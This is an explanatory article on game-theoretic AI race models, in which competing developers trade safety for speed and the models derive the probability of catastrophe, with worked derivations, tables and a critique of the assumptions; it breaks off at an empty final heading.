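# AI race models in which competition sets the probability of disaster

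## What does it mean for disaster risk to come out of a race?

AI race models are small mathematical models of developers (companies, research teams or states) competing to build powerful artificial intelligence. Each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The modeller uses those choices to calculate the disaster probability, which is the chance that the race ends in an AI catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the first such model in *Racing to the Precipice*, and the trade-off between speed and safety remains central to later models.

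In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that proposal and the obvious obstacle to it: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Researchers use race models to work out when that reasoning holds and how much danger it produces.

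### Absent, fixed or chosen

There are three ways to treat catastrophe in a model of AI progress. The simplest is to leave it out, as many economists do when they study AI and growth. The second is to fix the probability of disaster in advance, say at 10 percent, so that nothing the players do changes it. Economists call such a quantity exogenous. The third is to make the probability depend on what the players choose, so that it is endogenous, meaning the model determines it.

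Suppose a government is deciding whether two AI companies should be allowed to merge. A model without catastrophe can show how the merger changes output and profits, but not how it affects safety. If the modeller fixes the risk of disaster at 10 percent, it stays at 10 percent whether or not the companies merge. The merger can raise or lower the risk only if the risk depends on how hard the companies race. A fixed, or exogenous, risk is therefore useful for deciding how to live with a given danger, but not for working out whether competition causes it.

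Modellers often let competition determine part of the disaster risk and set the rest by assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work). A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has 0.85. The states' choices therefore determine whether anyone runs the risk, but its size, 15 percent, is assumed. The paper bases that figure on expert surveys, in which median forecasts of human extinction are around 5 percent and one older set of answers put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Fifteen percent lies between these figures, but the surveys give no reason to choose it over other values in that range.

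Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also combines an assumed probability of disaster with an endogenous drop from it. The assumed figure is a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offered as a judgment in a worked example. Gan tunes the model so that three racing companies reproduce that figure. In the tuned model, the probability falls to about 6 percent under a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every developer at once, set at the pace that is best for the companies jointly.

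### From choices to a probability

To derive a probability of disaster from a race, the modeller first needs to predict what the developers will choose. The prediction is nearly always a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends and two coffee shops. Each friend has a different favourite, but both care more about being together than about the coffee. If both are at the same shop, neither wants to leave alone, so the game has two equilibria, one at each shop. In either case, one friend would rather they were both at the other shop. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and in a race it can be bad for every developer. Armstrong and colleagues picture developers reaching theirs in small steps, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

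A race differs from a decision problem because it has several players who all optimise. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) draws this distinction for older research on innovation. In one tradition, a single firm plans its research against "rivals" whose behaviour the economist specifies in advance. In the other, every firm chooses its best response to what the others do. Only the second tradition can show competitors pushing one another into an outcome none of them wanted.

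The next part of the model is the contest, the rule that turns speed or effort into a chance of winning. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* defines a contest as several agents competing for a prize through costly actions. Its examples include lawsuits, wars and patent races. The most common rule gives each contestant a chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort, so a contestant that supplies 3 of the 10 units of effort wins 30 percent of the time. Gan instead uses a rule in which only the gap between arrival dates matters. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning by the same factor, and a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

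Some modellers treat disaster as a single draw at the finish line. Others let the danger run through time, and for that they need a hazard rate: the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Take a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year. Adding up twelve months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, but the probability of disaster is slightly smaller than 12 percent, because a disaster in March leaves no world in which to have another in April. The exact conversion is

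probability of disaster = 1 − exp(−cumulative hazard),

and 1 − exp(−0.12) is about 0.113, or 11 percent. The rate need not be constant. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh it is zero as long as the leading firm's capability stays within a safety threshold, and it jumps or climbs once the firm goes past it. One adds up the rate over time in the same way.

The correction hardly matters at low levels of risk but matters a good deal at high ones. This affects comparisons between models, because the same proportional cut in hazard can lower the probability of disaster by very different amounts depending on the starting level. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent. Halving the hazard of 0.12 in the one-year case lowers the probability only from 11 to 6 percent.

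The last concept is the hazard externality, Gan's name for the part of the danger that a self-interested developer creates but ignores. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the harm from a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) falls on winner and loser alike, not only on the developer that deployed it. If there are three equal companies, any of which could destroy the stakes of all three, a company that speeds up counts only its own third of the loss it risks for the industry and ignores the two thirds that would fall on its rivals. None of the companies counts losses to the public.

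### A race small enough to solve by hand

The following illustration does not come from a published model. Each of N developers has a budget of 1 and spends x on speed and 1 − x on safety. A developer wins the race with probability equal to its x divided by the sum of all the developers' x, and the winner avoids disaster with probability 1 − x. A developer's utility is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 otherwise, even if another developer wins safely.

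Let Y stand for the total that the other developers spend on speed. A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its chance of avoiding disaster:

x(1 − x) / (x + Y).

To find the best x, differentiate and set the result to zero. After cancelling terms this leaves

Y − x² − 2xY = 0.

The left side falls as x rises, so the solution is a maximum and there is only one. The developers are identical, so look for an equilibrium in which all of them pick the same x. Then Y = (N − 1)x, and substituting gives (N − 1)x = (2N − 1)x², hence

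x = (N − 1) / (2N − 1).

The winner causes a disaster with probability x, so x is also the overall probability of disaster. It is 1/3 with two developers, 2/5 with three and 4/9 with five, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of developers grows. A single developer wins at any speed above zero, so it chooses a speed close to zero and the risk falls to almost zero.

Suppose two developers both begin almost perfectly safe, each spending 1 percent of its budget on speed. Each can expect a payoff of 0.495. If one moves to 9 percent while the other stays put, it wins nine times out of ten, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.82. The other's best reply to 9 percent is 22 percent, the best reply to that is 30, then 32, and the sequence settles at 33. There each developer expects a payoff of 0.33, down from 0.495. Each still has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster is now one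 in three. Both would be better off under a common rule that held them at 1 percent, but each would break it if it could.

The 33 percent figure deserves no real weight, because it follows from the assumption that safety falls in a straight line as speed rises. If the first cuts in safety instead add little risk, so that the winner avoids disaster with probability 1 − x², the same steps give a much lower disaster probability of (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

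| Developers | Disaster probability, safety = 1 − x | Disaster probability, safety = 1 − x² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% |

The change alters the level of risk but not the direction in which it moves. An endogenous probability therefore depends on assumptions just as much as one put in by hand. The assumptions are now in the rules that produce the number, which makes them harder to see but easier to argue about one at a time.

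The example also leaves out the hazard externality. The loser gets 0 whether the winner's AI is safe or disastrous, so no developer suffers from a rival's carelessness, and the disaster risk comes entirely from the contest. The externality appears if the loser gets half a prize whenever the winner's AI is safe. With two developers and the original straight-line safety, the disaster probability then drops to 20 percent, because losing is no longer as bad as disaster. But each developer now endangers the other's half prize and takes no account of it. Fining a developer half a prize each time its AI causes a disaster, which is exactly what the rival loses, lowers the probability further, to 12.5 percent. The contest keeps it from falling to zero. If the winner were drawn by lot, speed would not improve a developer's chance of winning, and neither developer would give up any safety for it.

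### The patent races behind the AI races

Most of these modeling tools come from the economics of patent races, above all from Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, and from Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). In the version that Vickers sets out, several firms compete to make an invention, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. This version also has a hazard rate, but it measures a firm's chance of making the discovery in the next moment, which rises with the firm's effort. A firm's chance of being first is then its own effort divided by total effort, the same contest rule as in the example above.

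When more firms join Loury's patent race, each does less research, although the total rises and the invention arrives sooner. In the budget-splitting example, by contrast, more rivals make each developer go faster. A firm in Loury's race pays for its research at the start, win or lose, so a smaller chance of winning makes the spending less attractive. A developer's cuts to safety do harm only if it wins, because only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. As more rivals join and its chance of winning falls, the expected harm from cutting safety falls too.

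In early models of patent races, the harm from competition is wasted money. Loury found that firms duplicate one another's work, that each spends more than would be best for society, and that too many of them enter. A firm that loses the race loses no more than it spent on research. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish their model from these early ones because in theirs, research generates a disaster hazard common to all the firms.

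## How does the original race model produce a disaster probability?

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, a team can speed up only by giving up safety, whereas a firm in a patent race speeds up by spending money. They described the model in a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. The model is short enough for a patient reader to rederive in full.

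### The rules

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which stands for how quickly it could build powerful AI if it took no precautions at all. Capability is a matter of luck: each team draws its own, independently of the others, from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster for everyone. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

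Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9, while its rival has 1.2 and 0.5. Subtracting safety from capability gives scores of 0.6 and 0.7, so the weaker team wins and the disaster probability is 50 percent. The stronger team would have won with any safety level below 0.8.

Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point, and µ determines how much that point matters. If µ is 10, two teams typically differ by several points of capability, so losing one point rarely changes which team wins. If µ is 0.1, a small cut in safety can put the weakest team ahead of the strongest. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Armstrong and colleagues offer no way to estimate µ and instead plot their results over a range of values.

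A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The enmity e runs from 0 to 1. At 0.4, a team regards a rival's safe win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it regards the two as equally bad. Because e is measured relative to the loss from disaster, a worse disaster means a smaller e if the team's dislike of a rival's win stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

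If a team wins instead of a rival with the same safety level s, its expected payoff rises from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of e × s. The amount of safety a team gives up for that gain depends on what it knows when it chooses its safety level.

### When nobody knows anyone's capability

In the no-information case, a team does not know any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because people knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

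All the teams are in the same position, so look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because whatever the best rival's capability is, that is the chance that the team's own lies within ε below it. The expected gain is therefore

ε × e × s / µ.

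The cost comes from the races it would have won anyway, which are now less safe by ε. That is ε/n. When gain and cost are equal, the team has no reason to move in either direction, and this gives

s = µ / (en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose 1. The disaster probability is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.

When e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero, but with five teams the safety level drops to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount in both races, but the expected loss from the cut is smaller when the team is less likely to win, as in the budget-splitting race.

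Teams abandon all safety precautions only when µ is zero, because the smallest cut in safety then decides the winner. *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a similar race, and *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes from 2015, explains why teams usually keep some precautions. Winning is worth nothing to a team that takes no precautions, so it would often accept a smaller chance of winning in return for a better outcome if it wins.

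### When each team knows only its own capability

Under private information, each team knows its own capability x and can choose its safety level s based on x. The equilibrium is now a rule s(x) that is best for each team when all the others follow it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable teams end up with higher scores, reasoning that otherwise a team could do better by discarding some of its capability. The most capable team then always wins.

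A team with capability x beats one rival with probability x/µ, and all n − 1 of them with probability (x/µ)^(n−1). If it cuts its safety by ε, those wins become less safe, at an expected cost of

ε × (x/µ)^(n−1).

In return it moves past some slightly stronger teams. How many depends on how tightly the scores bunch together. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, so if two teams differ by a small amount d in capability, their scores differ by only (1 − s′) × d, where s′ is the slope of the rule s(x). A cut of ε therefore carries a team past rivals with up to ε/(1 − s′) more capability. Its chance of winning rises by

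ε × (n − 1) × x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′) × µ^(n−1)),

and each extra win is worth e × s. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling leaves

e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′).

A straight line s = kx solves this if e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, which gives

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. The equation has other solutions, but in all of them s runs off to plus or minus infinity as capability approaches zero, and a safety level has to stay between 0 and 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. To get the disaster probability, average 1 − s(x) over the likely capabilities of the best team.

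### When everyone can see everyone

Under public information, the leader can always win by lowering its safety far enough, and how far depends on the runner-up.

Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is almost exactly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when

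s − Δ = (1 − e)s, or s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead, Δ, is larger than the enmity, e. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. If it chose 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing. When the leader chooses 0.6, the runner-up would have to go below 0.3 to win, and losing already gives it 0.3.

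*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft that borrows the 2013 race, explains why the leader doesn't become safer even though the runner-up is content to lose. The runner-up picks the safety level that leaves the two exactly tied, and ties go to the leader. In the example, the runner-up's safety level is 0.3, so the leader would lose if it raised its own above 0.6.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same pair of safety levels differently. It models a race between two states in which luck helps decide the winner, then lets the luck shrink toward zero. This approach is useful because a race with no luck at all also has other equilibria, and the leader's safety can settle anywhere between Δ and Δ/e. For example, the runner-up could choose a safety level of zero and force the leader down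 to 0.3. That choice would be terrible for the runner-up if it won, but does it no harm because it loses. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 2, the most reckless of these equilibria would produce a disaster 42 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent at Δ/e. Even a little luck rules out the other equilibria, because a runner-up that might win by accident wants a safety level at which winning is worth something.

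### The disaster probabilities

| Information | Safety level (at most 1) | Disaster probability, low µ | Disaster probability, high µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Private | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − (n × µ)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1) × µ^n) |
| Public | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1) × µ^n) |

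In the private case with low µ, the numerator is n times µ. Plain-text copies of the report run the two letters together, so the product is easy to misread as µ to the power n. That reading would give a negative probability for five teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

Putting numbers into the formulas gives the following disaster probabilities.

| Teams | e | µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
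| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The model's disaster probabilities deserve little trust, because they range from zero to 78 percent depending on a parameter that nobody has measured. How they change with the model's inputs is more interesting. As expected, lower enmity and higher µ reduce the risk or leave it at zero. The effects of information and of extra teams are less obvious.

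### Why information hurts

Armstrong and colleagues find that disaster is always least likely when teams have no information, a result they call surprising. Teams are also worse off when they know more. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 with no information, 0.33 with private information and 0.29 with public information.

Private information makes the race more dangerous because the teams' scores bunch together. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1. If neither team knows its capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If each knows its own, the winner's safety averages only 0.33. Strong teams use their advantage to be safer, which brings their scores closer to those of weak teams. A cut in safety then overtakes twice as many possible rivals, so every team cuts further. Without the bunching, each team would set its safety equal to its capability. The stronger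 team would then be both the winner and the safer team, and the winner's safety would average 0.67.

Public information increases the danger when two teams are close in capability. If e = 1, a team that leads by 0.1 can set its safety level no higher than 0.1 without falling behind, however capable it is. Under private information, a very capable team is careful because it expects to win anyway and doesn't know when a rival is close behind.

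This also explains why public information is so much worse when µ is large. In the private case, a dangerous winner must have low capability, so every other team must too, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^n. In the public case, the runner-up only has to be close to the winner, and that probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. With two teams and e = 1, doubling µ from 4 to 8 cuts the risk from 8.3 to 2.1 percent under private information, but only from 23 to 12 percent under public information.

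Public information can be the safer of the two when both µ and enmity are low, as in the last row of the table. The runner-up can see how reckless it would have to be to win, and because it does not much mind losing, it does not try. For two teams with e = 0.5, the ranking reverses when µ rises above about 1.7. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about their capabilities when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

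The private-information formula also has an odd feature that the original paper does not discuss. With two teams and µ = 2, the disaster probability falls only to 8 percent as enmity approaches zero, even though the teams then barely care who wins. A weak team will not choose more safety than its capability allows, because an even weaker and less careful team would then overtake it. This seems to result from the rule that the highest score always wins. When Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race, states choose full safety as enmity disappears. At high enmity, luck can also reverse whether private or public information is safer, so the claim that openness between hostile rivals is dangerous holds only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

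### When extra teams help

Adding teams never lowers the risk in the no-information and public-information cases, but it sometimes does under private information. For example, with e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk under private information falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote that under private information only teams of low capability take risks, and that such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams. This explanation is incomplete, because the capability below which teams take risks also rises with the number of teams. With two teams, this threshold is 1.5. Both teams fall below it 14 percent of the time, and the winner then causes a disaster one time in three on average, so the overall probability of disaster is 4.7 percent. With five teams, the threshold is 3, and all five fall below it 24 percent of the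 time, so the winner is more likely to take some risk than with two teams. But the most capable of those five tends to be just below the threshold, where safety is nearly complete, so the winner then causes a disaster only one time in six on average.

Going from two teams to five lowers the risk by 0.7 of a percentage point, and only if µ is above about 3.8. At µ = 2, the same change raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent. Armstrong and colleagues sensibly conclude that merging teams is usually the better policy. Splitting them would help only in special circumstances, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about one another's capabilities.

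### Turning a policy into a change in enmity

Enmity is easier to influence than µ, which depends mostly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues mention building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims as ways to reduce it. Bova and colleagues analyze a more specific proposal, the windfall clause, under which firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI.

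If the clause makes the winner donate everything, a firm gets the same whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to give up safety for speed. In the formulas, e drops to zero, and so does the disaster probability. The firms still have to decide whether safe AI is worth having if the profits are given away. With two firms, e = 0.5, µ = 2 and public information, each can expect a payoff of about 0.58 without the clause. Agreeing to donate everything leaves them better off if they consider the donations no more than about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign as the race gets more dangerous, because they can expect less from racing without the clause. They also point out that a firm that wins on this scale may have the power to obstruct the courts and keep the money.

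### Does the argument hold up?

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the model's simplifications in two footnotes. The model could give teams fuzzy information about capability or different enmities, make safety levels and outcomes uncertain, or let the race unfold over time "rather than rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium". They consider the simple version good enough for useful insights. The abstract of the 2016 version adds a caveat about more realistic models.

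The most serious of these limits is probably that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot slow down after a near miss, match a rival's restraint or punish a rival's haste. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own two-state model, and expect that in a race over time a state would pause until it valued further safety less than getting ahead. Information can also have a different effect when the race runs over time. Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

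The assumption that all teams have the same enmity is easy to drop in the public case. The leader's own enmity doesn't affect its choice of safety level. Each rival sets a ceiling on the leader's safety, equal to the rival's distance behind the leader divided by the rival's enmity, and the leader must stay within the lowest ceiling. A hostile team in third place may therefore matter more than a friendly runner-up, and the average enmity in a race can be a poor guide to its danger. For example, a runner-up that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.3 allows the leader full safety, but a third team that is 0.5 behind with an enmity of 1 forces the leader down to 0.5.

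Armstrong and colleagues also state that only the winner's safety counts, and they justify this by defining a careless team that causes a disaster first as the winner. This covers accidents before the finish but not after it, and Roussel and colleagues observe that a developer that loses may still build its own AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too. With two competitors, no information, e = 1 and µ = 2, the original model gives its most reassuring result, a disaster probability of zero. For the same case, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives 50 percent if winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and the highest score still wins for certain. Each side gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer.

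In the no-information and private cases, Armstrong and colleagues check only that a team can't gain from a small change in safety. They don't mention that this leaves open whether it could gain from a large one. It can't, because in both cases a team's expected payoff rises steadily as its safety approaches the equilibrium level from either side, so the solutions hold. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that, for two states, each of these cases has only one symmetric equilibrium.

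The model assumes that each point of safety lowers a team's score by one point. Miles Brundage questioned this assumption in a comment included in *Superintelligence 28*. He argued that customers may reward careful companies, and that safety and capability may support each other if AI comes to depend on long and frequent interaction with people. If safety didn't slow teams down, every team would choose a safety level of 1, and the disaster probability would be zero regardless of how many teams there were or how much they hated one another.

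## Do more rivals, more resources or safer technology change the risk?

The teams in the 2013 model have no budgets to divide, but real developers must split limited researchers and chips between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) builds its model around this constraint. Several firms race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Resources a firm puts into speed improve its chance of being first and bring AGI closer, while those it puts into safety lower the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm, including the winner.

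In one model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race both faster and more dangerous. The industry has no more chips or researchers than before, but it uses a larger share of them for speed. Extra teams also nearly always raise the risk in the 2013 model.

### Racing when AGI is a bad bet

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they can expect to lose from the arrival of AGI. Below that size, they can expect to gain.

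A much simpler race, made up here for illustration, behaves the same way. N identical firms share a pool of resources equally. If a firm spends a share *a* of its resources on speed and wins, it causes a disaster with probability *a*. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to every firm. AGI arrives at a random time, sooner on average if the firms spend more on speed. If the whole pool went into speed, the average wait would be two years. The firms discount future payoffs at 5 percent a year.

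Each firm's expected payoff is then

(a(1 − 2a) − sum of rivals' squared shares) / (k + sum of all firms' shares).

The first term is the firm's rate of winning, a, times the average value of a win, which is (1 − a) − a. A rival that spends a share b on speed wins at rate b and then causes a disaster with probability b, so it costs the firm b². The constant k measures impatience: it is the discount rate divided by the arrival rate that one firm would achieve by spending everything on speed, which comes to 0.1 × N. Differentiating, and then setting all the shares equal, gives

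(3N − 1)a² − (N − 1 − 4k)a − k = 0.

| Firms | Disaster probability | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Disaster probability with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.71 | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 0.17 | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | −0.13 | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | −0.22 | 31% |

The critical size here is three firms. In a race of five, every firm would be better off if AGI never arrived, but a firm that dropped out would raise its discounted expected loss from 0.09 to 0.19, because its four rivals would still endanger it and it could no longer win. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Since a catastrophe would hit firms outside the market too, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The article suggests this is why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing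 billions in it.

The number of firms above which AGI becomes a losing bet depends on how bad the disaster is. In the illustration, that number is 2 + 1/D, where D is the disaster's harm divided by the value of the prize. If the harm is half the prize's value, the number is four. If the harm is ten times the prize's value, three firms are already too many.

### Why extra resources can help or hurt

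In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical size and raises the risk when the number is above it. Impatience explains this reversal, which also appears in the last column of the table.

A firm that puts more resources into speed is more likely to win, but it also brings forward the date at which some firm wins. With two firms, an earlier date is better for each firm on average, so impatience gives them a reason to hurry. If both have ten times the resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so impatience matters less and they can be more careful. With five firms, an earlier date is worse for each firm on average, so each has a reason to hold back to delay it. Extra resources weaken that reason, because one firm's restraint then causes only a short delay. With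 exactly three firms, each firm is indifferent to when AGI arrives, and extra resources don't change the risk.

The illustration assumes that the risk depends on the share of resources a firm gives to safety. If it depends on the amount instead, extra resources also improve safety directly, and they reduce the risk over a wider range of market sizes. Whether extra resources raise or lower the risk in a real industry therefore depends on whether a fixed amount of safety research is enough or whether it has to grow along with everything else, and neither model can establish which is true.

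This makes a limit on computing power an unreliable safety measure, because it can help in a crowded race but do harm in a race between two firms. Dziuda recommends keeping the number of competitors small and then supporting those that remain. This would give up some of the usual benefits of competition and would be hard to reverse if the estimate of the critical size turned out to be wrong.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by committing to move more slowly and safely, because its rivals then slow down too. In the two-firm illustration, each firm spends 22 percent on speed. If one binds itself to 19 percent, the other drops to about 21, and the probability of disaster falls from 22 to 20 percent. The committed firm's expected payoff rises only from 0.116 to 0.119, while its rival's rises to 0.143, so each would rather the other made the commitment. A rule that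 binds every firm avoids this problem, and Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may ask for one out of self-interest.

A cautious public project is another way to add a slower competitor to the race. Suppose a government enters the two-firm race with as many resources as either firm but spends only 10 percent of them on speed. The probability of disaster falls from 22 to 21 percent, whereas a third private firm of the same size would raise it to 25 percent. The risk falls because the public project wins some of the races. The private firms each spend 23 percent of their resources on speed, slightly more than before, because they have gained a competitor. According to the Harris School of Public Policy article, a public project in the full model can also encourage private firms to be more cautious. In the illustration, that happens only if the project replaces a private firm.

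### Are two rivals worse than ten?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In its model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but beyond an unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe. Whether anyone crosses that threshold depends on the least restrained developer. A single developer is still the safest case, but two rivals are the most reckless, and each further rival makes all of them more careful.

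If developers are equally matched, loosening safety slightly raises a developer's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This factor falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. The danger added by loosening barely changes, because a developer that loosens more than the others endangers itself whether or not it wins. But in the budget-splitting race, only the winner's carelessness does harm, so the expected harm from a developer's carelessness shrinks as rivals join.

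Polborn's result that two rivals are the most dangerous number holds only if each developer values victory less than it fears catastrophe. If victory is worth more than that, the equilibrium condition implies that three rivals are more dangerous than two. If a slight advantage almost guarantees victory, developers drop all restrictions even for a trivial prize. Every developer matches the one with the loosest restrictions, so the outcome depends only on the developer keenest to win, and making the others more cautious doesn't reduce the risk.

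The two models give different results because one assumes that a developer that loses the race can still cause the disaster, while the other assumes that only the winner can. A merger that takes an industry from ten developers to two may raise the risk in the first model but lowers it in the second. In both, going from two developers to one lowers the risk. Neither model gives a realistic estimate of the size of the effect. Gan tries to estimate it for a takeoff period, the time AI takes to go from automating AI research to surpassing human experts.

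### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a self-described preliminary paper, shows how this tendency can stop safety research from reducing the risk of disaster in a race between two states.

Each of the two states has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. In every period, it can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. The newest version it can build is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster. Older versions are weaker but safer, because the state understands them better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1, and losing reduces a state's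 payoff by e, which represents the enmity between them.

In one of their examples, the enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Deploying an older version carries a 5 percent chance of disaster per attempt. The authors then vary the danger of the newest version:

| Chance of disaster per attempt with the newest version | What the states do | Overall disaster probability |
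|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the older version | 4% |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys the older version and the laggard waits; if tied, both deploy the newest | 9% to 10% |
| Below about 17% | Both deploy the newest version at once | Up to 18% |

If researchers reduce the danger of the newest version from 22 to 16 percent per attempt, the states stop waiting, and the probability that the race ends in disaster rises from 4 to 17 percent. The thresholds come from the paper, and the overall probabilities come from solving the example with the paper's other settings.

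Further safety improvements do reduce the risk. Once the danger per attempt is below 17 percent, both states are already as reckless as they can be, so safer technology can't make them any less cautious. Cutting the danger from 16 to 6 percent per attempt lowers the overall probability of disaster from 17 to about 6 percent. That is still higher than the 4 percent the states achieved when the technology was dangerous enough that they chose to wait.

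Safety research lowers the risk more reliably when the rivals are hostile. At an enmity of 0.6, the two thresholds rise to about 31 and 34 percent, so a cut from 22 to 16 percent reduces the overall risk when the states would have deployed the newest version anyway. Lower enmity still never raises the risk in Stafford and colleagues' model, so they don't conclude that hostility is useful. In some cases, they advise researchers to hold back a small safety advance until it has grown into a large one, or to make the less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

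The sudden jumps arise largely because the model has only three levels of knowledge. If states could adjust their caution smoothly, they might offset only part of each safety improvement by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* allows for both this weaker effect and a full reversal, in which the improvement increases the overall risk. No such reversal occurs in the 2013 model, where raising µ makes full safety less of a disadvantage in the race and never increases the risk. The case for withholding safety research therefore seems weak unless there is evidence that developers are holding back a specific system because they consider it too dangerous.

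### Helping the laggard, or paying it to stay out

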